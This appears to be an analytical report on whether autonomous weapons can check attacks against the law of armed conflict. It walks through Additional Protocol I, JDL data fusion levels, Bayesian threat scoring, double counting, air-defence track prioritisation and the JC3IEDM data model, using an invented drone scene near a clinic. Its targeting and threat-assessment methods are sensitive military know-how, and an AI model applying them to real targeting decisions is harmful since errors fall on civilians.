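# Data fusion, situation assessment and military ontologies as inputs to weapon constraints

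## What must a weapon constraint know about the scene?

Data fusion is the combining of data from several sensors or sources to estimate the state of something in the world, such as where a vehicle is and what type it is. Armed forces use software to fuse battlefield data from cameras, radars, intercepted signals and people's reports, and commanders use the results to decide where to send forces and what to shoot at. Some roboticists have proposed that a weapon's software, if it held a good enough description of the scene, could also compare a planned attack with the law of armed conflict and refuse attacks that break it.

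The proposal matters most for autonomous weapons. The International Committee of the Red Cross's position paper *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, first published in October 2025, defines these as weapons that select targets and apply force to them without human intervention once a person has activated them. Sensor readings trigger the strike when they match a "target profile", a general description such as the shape, heat signature and speed of a type of military vehicle. According to the paper, militaries now typically use such weapons against missiles, radars and warships, mostly where no civilians are present and almost always with an operator who can intervene. Few facts are in dispute there, since a target such as an incoming missile is clearly military. A constraint needs more facts when the weapon operates where soldiers and civilians mix.

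A weapon constraint is a machine-checkable rule that forbids or permits an attack according to recorded facts. The roboticist Ronald Arkin built his ethical governor, a software component that blocks a robot's lethal action if it breaks encoded rules, around constraints of this sort. In its simplest form, a constraint on attacks against people could read:

`permit attack on p only if (combatant(p) or participating(p)) and not out_of_action(p)`

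Here p is a person, "participating" means that a civilian is taking a direct part in the fighting, and "out of action" covers anyone who is surrendering, wounded or otherwise defenceless. A person or a system has to mark each term true or false before the software can check anything. The check itself is trivial logic. If an analyst or an image classifier has wrongly entered a farmer as a combatant, the software will apply its rule correctly and still permit an attack on the farmer. A guarantee that a weapon will obey the law therefore depends mostly on the accuracy of these entries.

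Forbidding an attack also takes less information than permitting one. One true entry under "out of action" stops the attack, whatever the other entries are. To permit it, the software needs both a correct positive entry for status or conduct and a correct negative entry for surrender and injury.

### An invented scene

In an invented example, a pickup truck with four adults in it stops at a walled compound 60 metres from a clinic, and one of the four carries a long tube inside. A drone films this from overhead. The footage is consistent with the tube being part of a mortar or a length of drainpipe, and with the four being a mortar crew, plumbers, or one fighter and three neighbours who gave him a lift.

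A sensor is a device that measures something physical, such as light, heat, movement or sound. In this scene, the sensor is the drone's camera. A track is a system's running record of one object's position, motion and estimated identity. The pickup would have a track, and each of the four adults might have one too. A database is an organised store of records that people and programs can search and update, and one record might give the clinic's name and coordinates. An ontology is a formal vocabulary of classes and relations, with logical definitions from which software can draw inferences. If the ontology defines every clinic as a medical unit and every medical unit as specially protected, software can infer that this clinic is specially protected without anyone having entered that fact.

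### The rules as legal texts

No binding treaty governs autonomous weapons as a class. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons has 128 member states, which decide by consensus. At its November 2026 review conference, they agreed to two more years of work on a possible accord but did not commit to binding rules, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026).

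International humanitarian law (IHL), the law that governs conduct in armed conflict, still applies to these weapons. The rules a constraint would encode are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions of 1949. By June 2025, 175 states had ratified it, according to the encyclopedia entry *Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions*. The United States, Iran and Pakistan have signed but not ratified it, and Israel, India and Turkey have not signed it. Customary law can bind a state that has not ratified the treaty, and the ICRC cites a customary rule alongside nearly every article it cites on the conduct of attacks.

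Article 48 sets out the basic rule of distinction, which requires the parties to a conflict to distinguish at all times between civilians and combatants, and between civilian objects and military objectives, and to direct their operations only against military objectives. Article 51 prohibits attacks on civilians. Under its third paragraph, civilians lose this protection only while they take a direct part in hostilities. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian who steals weapons from a military base. He keeps his protection if he wants to sell them but loses it during the theft if he wants to help the other side, even though a camera would record the same theft in both cases.

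Article 41 protects combatants who are *hors de combat*, meaning out of the fight through surrender, wounds or sickness. There is no single agreed gesture for surrender. The ICRC notes that some states, including Belgium and France, read a white flag as surrender, while Canada and the United States read it as a wish to negotiate. Sensor data from a soldier laying down a rifle and raising his hands can also look much like data from a soldier about to raise a rifle to his shoulder.

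Under Article 52(2), an object is a military objective only if it meets two conditions. It must make an effective contribution to military action by its nature, location, purpose or use, and its destruction, capture or neutralisation must offer a definite military advantage in the circumstances of the moment. A tank meets the first condition by its nature. A civilian vehicle that an army has requisitioned to carry troops to the front meets it by its use, but only while the army is using it that way. "Purpose" refers to how the enemy plans to use the object later. The compound in the invented scene could become a military objective by use or purpose, but hardly by nature.

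The Protocol also requires an attacker who doubts whether a person is a civilian to treat that person as one (Article 50(1)). Article 52(3) creates the same presumption for objects normally dedicated to civilian purposes, such as a house. A programmer can therefore make "civilian" the default for an empty status field. The ICRC also describes a looser test, under which the attacker assesses whether there are enough indicators to warrant an attack. Coding that test would require a threshold, which neither article supplies. The presumptions also don't cover doubt about whether a man is surrendering or how many people are behind the compound wall, so a designer would have to choose defaults for those cases.

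Article 51(4) also bans indiscriminate attacks, including any attack not directed at a specific military objective. Lawyers dispute how specific the objective must be. Bruun, Bo and Goussac (2023), in *Compliance with International Humanitarian Law*, a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, report that some read the phrase as allowing a class of targets, while others insist on one particular target when the weapon is autonomous. If a class is enough, the record might only need to describe mortar-carrying pickups, but under the stricter reading its entries must be about the particular pickup being targeted.

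The proportionality rule in Article 51(5)(b) prohibits an attack that may be expected to cause incidental civilian death, injury or damage, or a combination of these, that would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. People estimate both the harm and the advantage before the strike. The harm includes reasonably foreseeable indirect effects, so if the blast cut the clinic's power and patients died the next day, those deaths could count. The ICRC excludes speculative advantage, while several states, including Australia, France and the United Kingdom, hold that the advantage must be judged for the attack "as a whole" and not for its isolated parts. The article gives no ratio or unit for deciding what is "excessive".

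Article 57, on precautions in attack, requires attackers to take constant care to spare civilians, do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective, and choose means and methods that avoid or at least minimise civilian harm. "Feasible" means practically possible in the circumstances, military considerations included. If attackers learn that they were wrong about the target's military character, or that striking it would cause excessive harm, they must cancel or suspend the attack. They must give effective advance warning of attacks that may affect civilians, unless circumstances do not permit it. Where several targets offer a similar advantage, they must pick the one that endangers civilians least. The ICRC infers from these duties that commanders must decide on the basis of all sources reasonably available to them, and that the information must be timely and up to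 date.

### The facts the rules need

Turned into blanks that somebody has to fill, the articles require the following. The questions are those of the invented scene.

1. Status of each person (Articles 48 and 50(1)). Are the four adults members of an armed force or civilians?
2. Current conduct (Article 51(3)). If any of them is a civilian, is that person taking a direct part in hostilities at this moment?
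3. Surrender or injury (Article 41). Is anyone giving up, wounded, sick or unconscious?
4. Use of each object (Article 52). What do the pickup, the tube and the compound contribute to the enemy's military action, and is the clinic working as a clinic?
5. Civilians present (Articles 51(5)(b) and 57). Who else is in the compound, in the clinic and on the 60 metres between them?
6. Expected harm (Articles 51(5)(b) and 57). What would this particular munition do to those people and buildings, later effects included?
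7. Expected advantage (Articles 51(5)(b) and 52(2)). What would the attacker gain from destroying the target now?
8. Alternatives (Article 57). Would a smaller weapon, a later hour, a warning or a different target do?
9. Age and source of each fact (Article 57). Who or what supplied each entry above, and when?

Whether a complete list would be enough is disputed. Drawing on a workshop of 27 legal experts that their institute held in Stockholm in November 2022, Bruun and colleagues found wide agreement that IHL lets people use autonomous functions to support, inform and partly implement the judgements its rules require. The experts agreed as widely that there are limits, and one reason they gave was that some rules require judgements from context that nobody can translate into technical indicators. The ICRC says that decisions about who is a civilian and who is participating in hostilities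 "cannot be reduced to mathematical formulae or numerical values". If that is right, the nine items are a minimum, and an attack could pass on all of them and still be unlawful. A designer can reply that a constraint which can only refuse attacks does its job if it stops some unlawful ones that would otherwise go ahead, without settling whether the rest are lawful. One reliable item may be enough for that. The reply is fair, but it does not show that the weapon would attack only lawfully.

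The entries also come from different sources. Items 1 to 5 describe the scene, and better sensors may help with them. Item 6 is a forecast that depends on the munition as much as on the street. Item 7 depends on the commander's plan. The same mortar tube might matter a great deal the day before an assault and very little a week later, and a camera over the compound would not show the difference. Item 8 requires an inventory of the attacker's own forces.

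An attacker can sometimes learn that a target is protected only from a message. In the ICRC's text of *Additional Protocol I of 1977* (1977), Article 29 requires a party that notifies the enemy of medical flights to state how many aircraft will fly, their flight plans and their means of identification. The party that receives the notice must rapidly instruct the units concerned. If the notice were missing from a unit's database, the unit could not rely on the aircraft's shape or speed to supply the same information.

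Other entries can be false because someone has deliberately deceived the system. Article 37 prohibits perfidy, which includes killing an adversary after feigning surrender, wounds or civilian status. When someone feigns surrender, a sensor may record the gesture accurately while the entry drawn from it is wrong. Item 9 is on the list partly because a reviewer deciding how far to trust "civilian" or "surrendering" has to know what the entry is based on. Article 36 obliges a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. For a weapon with an onboard constraint, that review seems to need to cover the sources of the entries.

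The age of an entry matters as much as its source. In the ICRC's reading, an attack by an autonomous weapon begins when a person activates it, and the user must then assess every strike that might follow, over the whole area and period of operation, including all reasonably foreseeable changes. The ICRC adds in the same paper that technical features such as a self-deactivation mechanism do not by themselves fulfil the duty of precaution, and by that reasoning a constraint would not either. A constraint could still help fulfil the duty to cancel or suspend an attack, provided its entries are recent. If the drone films the pickup at 14:05 and the weapon reaches the compound at 14:25, the entry "four adults, no children" is twenty minutes old, but the rule on proportionality concerns whoever the commander should expect to be there at 14:25.

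## What do data fusion systems compute when they assess a situation or a threat?

An entry such as "four adults, no children" depends on several earlier estimates. People or programs have to find moving shapes in the drone's video, decide that they are people, follow each one from frame to frame and conclude that the four belong together. Engineers sort these jobs with the JDL model, a scheme of numbered levels named after the Joint Directors of Laboratories, a committee that oversaw research for the US Department of Defense. A subgroup of the committee drew up the model in the late 1980s to give a new field a common vocabulary. In *Evolution of the JDL Model*, Steinberg, Bowman and colleagues (2023) write that they "made it up" and claim no higher authority for it.

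Their history appeared in 2023 in *Perspectives on Information Fusion*, the magazine of the International Society of Information Fusion. They hold that data fusion can estimate the state of any entity, from a radio pulse to a battle. They name and define levels 0 to 4 roughly as follows; others added levels 5 and 6 later.

| Level | What it estimates or controls | Invented output for the pickup scene |
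|---|---|---|
| 0, signal assessment | Patterns in raw signals, below the scale of whole objects | A moving patch of 40 pixels in frame 212 |
| 1, entity assessment | Type, identity, position and motion of individual things | Track 17: pickup, stationary |
| 2, situation assessment | Relations among things, and what they add up to | Tracks 18 to 21 arrived in track 17 and entered the compound together; possible mortar crew |
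| 3, impact assessment | Courses of action and their outcomes | Mortar fire on a nearby base within 30 minutes: probability 0.3 |
| 4, system assessment | The state and performance of the fusion system itself | No view of the courtyard since 14:05 |
| 5, user refinement | The attention, trust and workload of the people using the system | Show this analyst the tube footage first |
| 6, mission management | The use of sensors and platforms for the mission | Send a second drone to look from the south |

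According to Passmore's 2026 preprint *Reclassifying Fusion*, Erik Blasch and Susan Plano proposed level 5 in 2002 because the model had left the operator outside the fusion process, and an ISIF working group then added level 6. Steinberg and colleagues class both levels as control of resources. Mission management uses the estimates to decide where the second drone should go, but it adds no estimate of the scene.

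Llinas, Bowman and colleagues, in *Revisiting the JDL Data Fusion Model II*, a conference paper of 2004, describe three steps that can occur at any level. Preparation puts the data on one clock, one map and one set of units. Association decides which data belong to the same entity, and estimation combines them. At level 1, suppose the drone places the pickup 100 metres east of a road junction with a typical error of 10 metres, while a ground radar places it at 112 metres with a typical error of 20. If the two errors are independent, the best combination weights each reading by the inverse of its squared error:

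`(100/10² + 112/20²) / (1/10² + 1/20²) = 102.4 metres`

The combined error is about 8.9 metres, smaller than either sensor's. A Kalman filter, the standard tool for tracking, repeats this calculation at each moment, using the position it predicts from the previous estimate in place of one reading. If the association step has gone wrong and the radar reading came from another truck, the calculation still runs normally but gives a position where neither truck is.

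At level 1, a tracker can use physics to discard impossible readings, such as one that puts a pickup a kilometre from the gate where it stood two seconds ago. Steinberg's *A Model for Situation and Threat Assessment*, a NATO keynote published in 2006, contrasts this with levels 2 and 3, where relevant evidence can come from anywhere and the causal models mostly concern how people and groups behave. Steinberg has much less confidence in those models than in models of motion. Of the nine items that the legal rules require, a track supplies position and perhaps type. Conduct, the use of objects and expected harm must be assessed at levels 2 and 3.

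### From threat refinement to impact assessment

White's *Data Fusion Lexicon* (1991) assigns position and identity to level 1 and relations among entities to level 2. It defines level 3 products as estimates of a hostile force's lethality and intent. Diagrams of the time label the levels object, situation, threat and process refinement. They put "source pre-processing" before these levels and have no level 0.

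Alan Steinberg, Christopher Bowman and Franklin White drafted the first large revision in 1998 and published it in 1999. They gave signal processing a level of its own and renamed level 3 "impact assessment". White's briefing from the period, *Data Fusion Group Perspective*, shows the old and new names of level 3 side by side.

Steinberg and colleagues say that they made the change partly so that the model would apply beyond tactical military work, and "threat" has little meaning in, say, medical imaging. The new name also corrected a limitation in military use. In Steinberg's definition, level 3 predicts the effects of actions by all the participants, including one's own side. It covers what the enemy's mortar would do to a base, how the enemy would respond to a patrol, and what one's own planned action would bring about. By that definition, the harm that a strike on the compound would do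 to people in the clinic is a level 3 output, whether or not any system computes it. Threat assessment remains the military part of the level, and estimates what an actor could and may do, and with what effect.

The 2004 paper by Llinas and colleagues reports a proposal to sort the levels by what a process associates and what it then estimates. Level 0 assigns observations to features and estimates signals. Level 1 assigns observations to entities and estimates their attributes. Level 2 associates entities and estimates their relations. Level 3 compares situations with an actor's goals and estimates how good or bad they are for that actor. A mechanised infantry brigade can be both a level 1 object with a position and a type, and a level 2 situation with companies and vehicles as its parts. Llinas and colleagues crossed out level 4 in the table because planning and controlling sensors belongs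 to management. *Revisions to the JDL Data Fusion Model*, a later handbook chapter by Steinberg and Bowman, kept the number and relabelled the level "Process Assessment". By 2023 it had become system assessment, which the authors still called an awkward fit.

Definitions also differ on which level covers intent. White's lexicon mentions it under both level 2 and level 3. The 1998 draft puts intent estimation in level 3, while the 2004 paper gives intent as an example of a level 2 relation. A designer who asks a supplier for "level 2 output" to feed a weapon constraint would have to ask separately whether it includes a guess at the four men's intent. Passmore counts at least ten naming conventions still in use, and notes that researchers who fuse images often use "level 2" to mean combining features. His count relies on his own catalogue of 1,647 methods, and he is promoting a replacement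 scheme, but the disagreement over intent appears in the founders' own papers.

### What the levels leave open

The levels classify functions and do not prescribe algorithms. Llinas and colleagues state that the model is not an architecture for building fusion systems, and that a system need not run the levels in order. For example, software can predict an incoming missile's point of impact, a level 3 output, directly from its track without working out which battery fired it.

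White's briefing pairs kinds of inference with techniques. From the lowest level up, the techniques are signal processing, estimation methods such as Kalman filters and Bayesian networks, neural networks and fuzzy logic, and finally expert systems and templates, which are paired with situation and threat analysis. In practice, techniques aren't confined to that order. Bayesian methods, for example, can group vehicles into military units, which is a level 2 task. Steinberg and colleagues call the pairing of numerical methods with low levels and symbolic methods with high levels a "perhaps forced marriage".

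People who built fusion systems found it hard to keep the levels separate. *Knowledge Processing Middleware* (2005), from a project on unmanned aircraft, reports that the levels interact in complex ways and concludes that engineers cannot feasibly specify and implement each one separately. Two decades after the levels were first defined, Kadar, Bosse and colleagues wrote in *Results from levels 2/3 fusion implementations* (2008) that nobody had fully explored how the levels interact.

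Steinberg and colleagues add that machine learning may infer situations directly from measurements. A network trained to label video "mortar crew" in one step might be more accurate than a chain of separate estimates, but it need not record the tube, how the men are grouped or how the compound is used. A weapon constraint would then have only the label to check, and a reviewer could not see which of the facts behind it was wrong.

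### The operator's picture

The JDL model describes processes that a machine or a person can carry out, while the engineer Mica Endsley's model describes a person's mental process. *Information Fusion for Situational Awareness* (Salerno, Hinman and colleagues, 2003) compares her three-stage model with the JDL levels. In perception, a person takes in the relevant elements of the scene and their status. In comprehension, she combines them with what she already knows and judges what they mean for her goals. In projection, she forecasts what will happen next. McGuinness and Foy later added a fourth stage, resolution, for choosing a course of action.

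An analyst watching the drone feed might perceive a pickup, four adults and a tube, comprehend that a mortar crew is setting up 60 metres from a clinic, and project that it will fire within half an hour. These three steps, which Endsley uses to describe situation awareness, resemble levels 1, 2 and 3 of the JDL model. The two schemes differ because Endsley treats situation awareness as a state of knowledge and situation assessment as the process of reaching it. The process can succeed without producing the state, for instance when the fusion system produces a correct assessment that the analyst never reads. Salerno and colleagues note that most of the available data can act as noise for the person deciding.

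An analyst can also understand a scene better than the system does. If she grew up in a farming district, she may see from the way a man swings the tube that it weighs very little. A weapon constraint works from records, so her understanding can stop an attack only if she types it in and the software has a field for it.

### Inferring relations

Steinberg follows the logician Keith Devlin in defining a situation as any structured part of reality. The structure consists of relations, which sensors seldom register. Steinberg sorts relations into logical, physical, functional, conventional and cognitive ones. In the pickup scene, "the truck is 60 metres from the clinic" is a physical relation, which a camera can measure. "This man is the crew's loader" is functional, "this man owns the truck" is conventional, and "this man knows the building is a clinic" is cognitive. Steinberg counts legal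 and other societal conventions as conventional relations, and membership of an armed force seems to belong there too.

Knowing everything about individuals is not enough to fill the gap. Steinberg's example is that nobody can infer from "x is healthy, wealthy and wise" that x is married to y. He lists five ways a system can identify relations and situations, and the pickup scene can illustrate most of them.

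1. From the states of entities to a relation between them. One man walks in step with another at a distance of a metre, so they are together.
2. From a relation to an entity that no sensor has seen. Steinberg's diagram has an air-defence battery, in which a fire-control radar implies missile launchers nearby.
3. From one relation to another. Steinberg's own example is that if x and y are communicating, they are cooperating.
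4. From a set of relations to a kind of situation. Four men, a truck and a tube make up a mortar crew at work.
5. From a present situation to one that has not happened yet. The crew is unloading now, so it will fire later.

These inferences can all be wrong, and Steinberg says they may be uncertain or conditional. For example, a system that infers cooperation from communication would wrongly conclude that a shopkeeper is cooperating with a militia commander who calls about an unpaid bill.

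For the output, Steinberg adapts Devlin's notion of an infon, a unit of information made up of a relation, the entities it links, a place, a time and a probability. An example would be:

`(carries, man_3, tube_1, compound gate, 14:05, 0.9)`

A situation is then a set of infons, often with fuzzy limits on what belongs in it. Infons can contain other infons, so a system can record the probability that the commander of a base believes the tube is a mortar. This format could hold much of what a weapon constraint needs, including the age of each fact. It has no standard place for a fact's source, but a system can link each relation to the measurements behind it, as Steinberg's relationship hypotheses do.

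### Capability, opportunity and intent

Steinberg's model treats a threat, meaning the potential for harmful action, as a product of an agent's capability, opportunity and intent. He credits the model to Eric Little and Galina Rogova, who followed a tradition in criminal investigation. White's lexicon already separated capability, the ability to carry out a course of action, from intention, the aim of carrying it out.

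Steinberg breaks each part down further. Capability covers the design of a weapon, the materials and skills to build it, and the means to deliver it. Opportunity covers access to a target and the target's vulnerabilities. Intent covers broad objectives such as security or revenge, the choice of means, and the targets and effects that the agent would like. If "product" means multiplication, which Steinberg doesn't spell out, the sum would be:

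`P(threat) = P(capability) × P(opportunity, given capability) × P(intent, given both)`

The conditions matter because capability, opportunity and intent are not independent. A mortar placed within range of a base gives its crew an opportunity to attack and is also evidence that they intend to. If the tube is actually a drainpipe, the first factor, capability, is zero and the other two don't matter.

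Observers can see capability and opportunity at least in part, since they involve equipment and distances. They have to infer intent, which Steinberg places in the agent's "perceptual state" along with goals, beliefs and plans. He also allows for reasoning about another side's beliefs, such as Blue's estimate of what Red believes about Blue. A drone that flies low enough for the men to hear may change what they do next, and that change is then a kind of evidence.

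None of this is a legal category. A civilian who has a mortar in his shed and wants to use it may score high on all three parts and still be protected because he is not yet taking a direct part in hostilities. A sleeping soldier scores low for the next hour but is a lawful target unless he is wounded or otherwise out of the fight.

### Rules and templates

A production rule has the form "if this, then that". Two rules for the compound might read:

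`if arrived_together(x, y) then cooperating(x, y)`

`if cooperating(x, y) and carries_weapon(x) then armed_group(x, y)`

Software can apply rules forwards, from the facts it holds to what follows from them. It can also work backwards from a question such as "is this an armed group?" to the facts that would answer it, which helps in deciding where to point the camera. Suppose three neighbours have given a fighter a lift. The first rule marks each neighbour as cooperating with the fighter, and the second marks each as part of an armed group. Both rules are plausible, and their great advantage is that an analyst can read them, but the conclusion is wrong for three of the four people.

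White defines a template as a model, in space and time, of the dispositions, movements and activities that characterise a military unit in its role. A hypothetical template for a mortar team might have six slots: three to five adults, a vehicle within 50 metres, a long tube, a baseplate or ammunition boxes, open sky above the position, and a likely target within range. The software fills the slots from the tracks and scores how closely they match the template. If the drone has seen no baseplate and has no view of the courtyard, the pickup scene fills four of the six slots.

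The score measures only how well the scene fits a mortar team, not how well it fits other explanations. Four plumbers carrying a length of pipe near the base would fill the same four slots. A real mortar team may also fit the template poorly, because doctrine changes and fighters who know the template can leave the truck a street away.

Analysts can run templates over an archive to find past cases, or over live data to raise an alert. Software can also learn the patterns from records, but Salerno and colleagues warn that the events of interest are rare, which makes them harder to learn and can produce many false positives and false negatives. For example, an archive might hold thousands of pickups at compounds but only a dozen mortar crews.

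### Plan recognition

Plan recognition also considers the order of actions. The system holds a library of plans, each a goal with the steps that lead to it, and compares observed actions with the library. A mortar team might arrive, carry in the tube, carry in the baseplate and ammunition, set up, fire, and leave. A plumbing crew might arrive, carry in pipe, carry in tools, shut off the water, work, and leave. Footage of the first two steps fits both plans.

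The software repeatedly lists the plans that could explain what the sensors have recorded, predicts what each makes likely next, and compares the predictions with what happens. Here the two plans differ in whether the men would carry a baseplate or a toolbag, so the system can request a close look at the next thing they carry. Steinberg describes a similar cycle for situations in general, in which software generates hypotheses, evaluates them, selects among them and requests further features where the hypotheses differ.

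A system that recognizes plans by matching observations to a library cannot identify a plan that is missing from the library, and it may match the observations to the nearest plan it has. It can also fail when people interrupt a plan, combine two errands in one trip or stage a false start to draw fire. Steinberg asks how a designer can get consistent and predictable performance without high-confidence models prepared beforehand, and leaves the question open.

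### Threat evaluation in air defence

Air defence suits these methods best because physics limits how aircraft can move, the sky holds few objects, and some of them broadcast their identity. Steinberg divides an air strike into a fixed series of stages: planning, preparation, launch, flight towards the target, weapon release, flight home and damage assessment. He sets the defender's tasks against these stages, from strategic warning and launch detection through tracking and identification to engagement. Threat evaluation mostly concerns the middle of this sequence, when aircraft are in the air and a crew has to decide which to deal with first.

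The system starts from an established track. It then identifies the aircraft, partly by sending a radio query that a friendly aircraft's transponder answers automatically. An answer is good evidence that the aircraft is friendly, but the lack of one is weaker evidence that it is an enemy, because transponders fail and civil aircraft may not carry the military kind. Flight plans and air corridors help explain some of the remaining tracks.

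Software then computes how near each aircraft would pass to the defended site if it kept its course. With r for the aircraft's position relative to the site and v for its velocity:

`time to closest approach: t = −(r · v) / |v|²`

`distance at closest approach: d = |r + t v|`

An aircraft 40 kilometres east and 9 north of the site, flying due west at 250 metres a second, will pass 9 kilometres away in 160 seconds. Another, 60 kilometres east and 2 north, flying due west at 300 metres a second, will pass 2 kilometres away in 200 seconds. The first aircraft ranks higher by time, but the second ranks higher by how close it will pass. Designers therefore combine these figures with altitude, speed, type and the estimated range of the aircraft's weapons into one score, and they have to choose the weights. In White's lexicon, the computer orders tracks by priority for the operators to consider.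 Software or a crew can then match weapons to the tracks at the top.

In terms of capability, opportunity and intent, the geometry mostly measures opportunity. An airliner on approach to a runway 2 kilometres from the site produces the same small distance as an attacker, and only identification separates the two. The score also ranks tracks by which the crew should look at first, and the top track on a quiet day may be harmless. A constraint that treated "highest threat" as "hostile" could therefore classify a harmless track as hostile.

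### Bayes' rule at the compound

A Bayesian network accounts for the plumbers by including the probability of the same evidence if the men were harmless. It consists of variables, arrows that run from each variable to those that depend on it, and a table of probabilities for each arrow or group of arrows. For the pickup, the top variable is hostile intent, which here means that the men plan an attack. What they carry and the road they take depend on that intent, and the reports depend on what observers see.

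The figures in this example are invented. Suppose that one in ten groups stopping at compounds like this one has hostile intent, so the prior probability is 0.10. Three cues arrive. A drone analyst reports a possible mortar tube, which happens for 40 per cent of hostile groups and 10 per cent of harmless ones, so the likelihood ratio is 4. An intelligence summary warns of a weapon at the compound, which happens for 30 per cent of hostile groups and 10 per cent of harmless ones, a ratio of 3. The truck came by a road that 50 per cent of hostile groups and 25 per cent of harmless ones use, a ratio of 2.

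Bayes' rule is simplest in odds. The prior odds are 0.10 to 0.90, or 1 to 9. If the cues are independent of one another once the intent is given, their ratios multiply:

`posterior odds = 1/9 × 4 × 3 × 2 = 24/9`

`posterior probability = 24 / (24 + 9) ≈ 0.73`

The analyst's report alone raises the probability from 0.10 to 0.31. Adding the summary raises it to 0.57, and adding the road raises it to 0.73. None of these cues would have raised it above 0.5 on its own.

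The answer depends heavily on the prior. With a prior of 0.01 instead of 0.10, the same three cues give a probability of about 0.20, and with a prior of 0.30 they give about 0.91. Someone has to decide which compounds count as "like this one", and a prior drawn only from places the army already suspected will be too high for an ordinary street. Sources also vary in reliability. Suppose there is an even chance that the analyst's feed was so poor that the analyst would make such a report a quarter of the time, whatever the men were doing. The probability of the report is then 0.325 for hostile groups and 0.175 for harmless ones, so the likelihood ratio falls from 4 to about 1.9. With the 0.10 prior, the final probability drops to 0.55.

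The absence of an expected cue is also evidence. If a drone with a clear view would see ammunition boxes in 70 per cent of hostile cases and 10 per cent of harmless ones, and sees none, the likelihood ratio is 0.3 to 0.9, or one third. Combining this absence with three supporting cues gives 0.47. If the drone did not have a clear view, not seeing boxes is not evidence either way.

### Counting the same report twice

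Now suppose that the officer who wrote the intelligence summary had no source but the drone analyst's report. The summary would then have followed from the report just as readily if the men were plumbers. Its likelihood ratio, given the report, is 1, and the sum becomes:

`posterior odds = 1/9 × 4 × 1 × 2 = 8/9`

`posterior probability = 8 / (8 + 9) ≈ 0.47`

Fusion engineers call this error double counting. A single sighting of a tube has been counted as two pieces of evidence, which raises the probability from slightly below one half to nearly three in four. A weapon constraint with a threshold of 0.5 for hostile intent would forbid an attack if the sighting were counted once and permit it if the sighting were counted twice, with the same men, truck and video. The error grows quickly as reports are copied. Five copies of the analyst's report, each treated as independent evidence with a likelihood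 ratio of 4, raise the probability from the prior of 0.10 to 0.99.

The same problem arises in tracking at level 1. If the drone's reading of the pickup's position enters the weighted average twice, the stated error falls from 10 metres to about 7, although nobody has measured anything new. In both cases the estimate may be roughly right, but the overstated confidence is harmful because people rely on it when deciding whether to strike now or look again.

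Partly dependent reports are harder to handle than outright copies. Two analysts who watch the same blurred footage, for example, will tend to make the same mistake. The correct step is to multiply by the ratio for the second report given the first, which lies between 1 and the ratio the report would have as independent evidence. If this ratio were 1.5 for the summary, the answer would be 0.57. Few armies have the records needed to estimate it. Salerno and colleagues similarly complain that most methods for learning from relational data assume independent samples, an assumption that is usually false.

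Exchange between the levels can make a system count the same evidence more than once. Level 1 identifies the tube as a probable mortar, so level 2 labels the men a probable mortar crew. That label goes back to level 1, where it raises the probability that the tube is a mortar, and the higher figure returns to level 2. Llinas and colleagues favour such exchange where its benefits outweigh its drawbacks, but they warn that it creates consistency problems and call for a criterion for stopping the cycle.

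Belief propagation, the method Steinberg sets out for passing probabilities round a network, has a partial safeguard built in. When a variable W sends its message to a neighbour X, the calculation is:

`message(W→X) = sum over states w of: evidence(w) × link(w, x) × product of messages to W from its neighbours other than X`

The words "other than X" prevent X's own evidence from being passed back to it as if it were W's. The results are exact if the network has no loops. If it does, evidence can still return to X through a third variable and be treated as new. Steinberg lists belief propagation in unconstrained networks among the unresolved technical issues in situation assessment.

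For reports, the practical remedy is pedigree, a record of where each item came from, which Llinas and colleagues list among the services that fusion across a network depends on. If the summary's record lists the analyst's report as its source, software can detect the dependence and count the tube once. If the record lists no source, a cautious system can assume that two similar reports share one and count only the stronger, which here gives 0.47 again. However, a summary based on an independent witness would then lose its weight too. The software can't tell which kind of summary it has from an entry that holds only "weapon at compound" and a time.

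## What do military databases and information models record?

The officer's summary in the double-counting example recorded a weapon, a place and a time, but no source. The information model, an agreed list of record types, fields and permitted values for exchanging military data, determines whether the officer could have entered one. Armies that fight together need such a list because each has its own command software. One army's system may store a truck and its latest position in one table while another's uses two, and the systems can't exchange data about the truck until somebody defines a common format.

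The Multilateral Interoperability Programme (MIP), a voluntary group of nations that develop command software, wrote an information model called the Joint Consultation, Command and Control Information Exchange Data Model, or JC3IEDM. *An Object-Oriented XML Schema for the MIP Joint Command, Control, and Consultation* (Gerz, Loaiza and Chaum, 2006) lists 25 member nations at the time, besides NATO itself. NATO's ratifying document, *Joint C3 Information Exchange Data Model* (2007), better known as STANAG 5525, is three pages long and only registers which nations accept the model. JC3IEDM was also the starting point for a formal language for military orders, meant for command software, simulations and robots.

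### How JC3IEDM describes a scene

JC3IEDM is a set of linked tables. Gerz and colleagues show fifteen that do not depend on any other table. Nine of them matter most for a weapon constraint, and the other six hold data such as locations, addresses and references to documents.

| Table | What it holds | Invented entry for the pickup scene |
|---|---|---|
| Object type | Classes of people, equipment and places | Pickup truck; light mortar |
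| Object item | Particular people, things and places | This pickup; the compound |
| Capability | What an object can do | The mortar's range |
| Affiliation | The country or group to which something belongs | A local militia |
| Action | Tasks and events, planned or actual | Man carries tube into compound |
| Context | Records that give the circumstances of others | The afternoon's picture of the district |
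| Rule of engagement | Limits on the use of force | Fire only on the commander's order |
| Candidate target list | Objects that staff have proposed as targets | The compound |
| Reporting data | Source, quality and time of a report | Drone video, 14:05 |

Storing types separately from items saves work, since staff enter a mortar's range once for the type and not again for every mortar. It also spreads mistakes. If the tube in the compound is a drainpipe but an analyst links it to the type "light mortar", software that looks up the type will give it a mortar's range.

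Steinberg's threat model consists of capability, opportunity and intent. Capability has its own table, and software can work out opportunity from locations and ranges, but none of the fifteen tables is for intent. An officer who thinks the men mean to shell the base could enter the shelling as a planned enemy action, but a reader might not be able to tell whether the record was based on the officer's guess or a captured order.

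The diagrams in *The Future of the JC3IEDM* (Gerz, 2010) show hostility as a status attached to an object rather than a fixed property of it, and one object can have any number of these statuses. An infantry patrol might enter "suspect" for a pickup truck at 13:50, and a drone unit might enter "neutral" for the same truck at 14:05. A weapon constraint that needs a single hostility value for the truck therefore needs a rule for choosing between reports. The obvious rule is to use the latest report, but that report might come from the less reliable observer.

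The model also has business rules, which state how entries must fit together. Gerz shows one in a formal constraint language, which says in effect:

`if x is a geographic or weather feature, then x has no hostility status`

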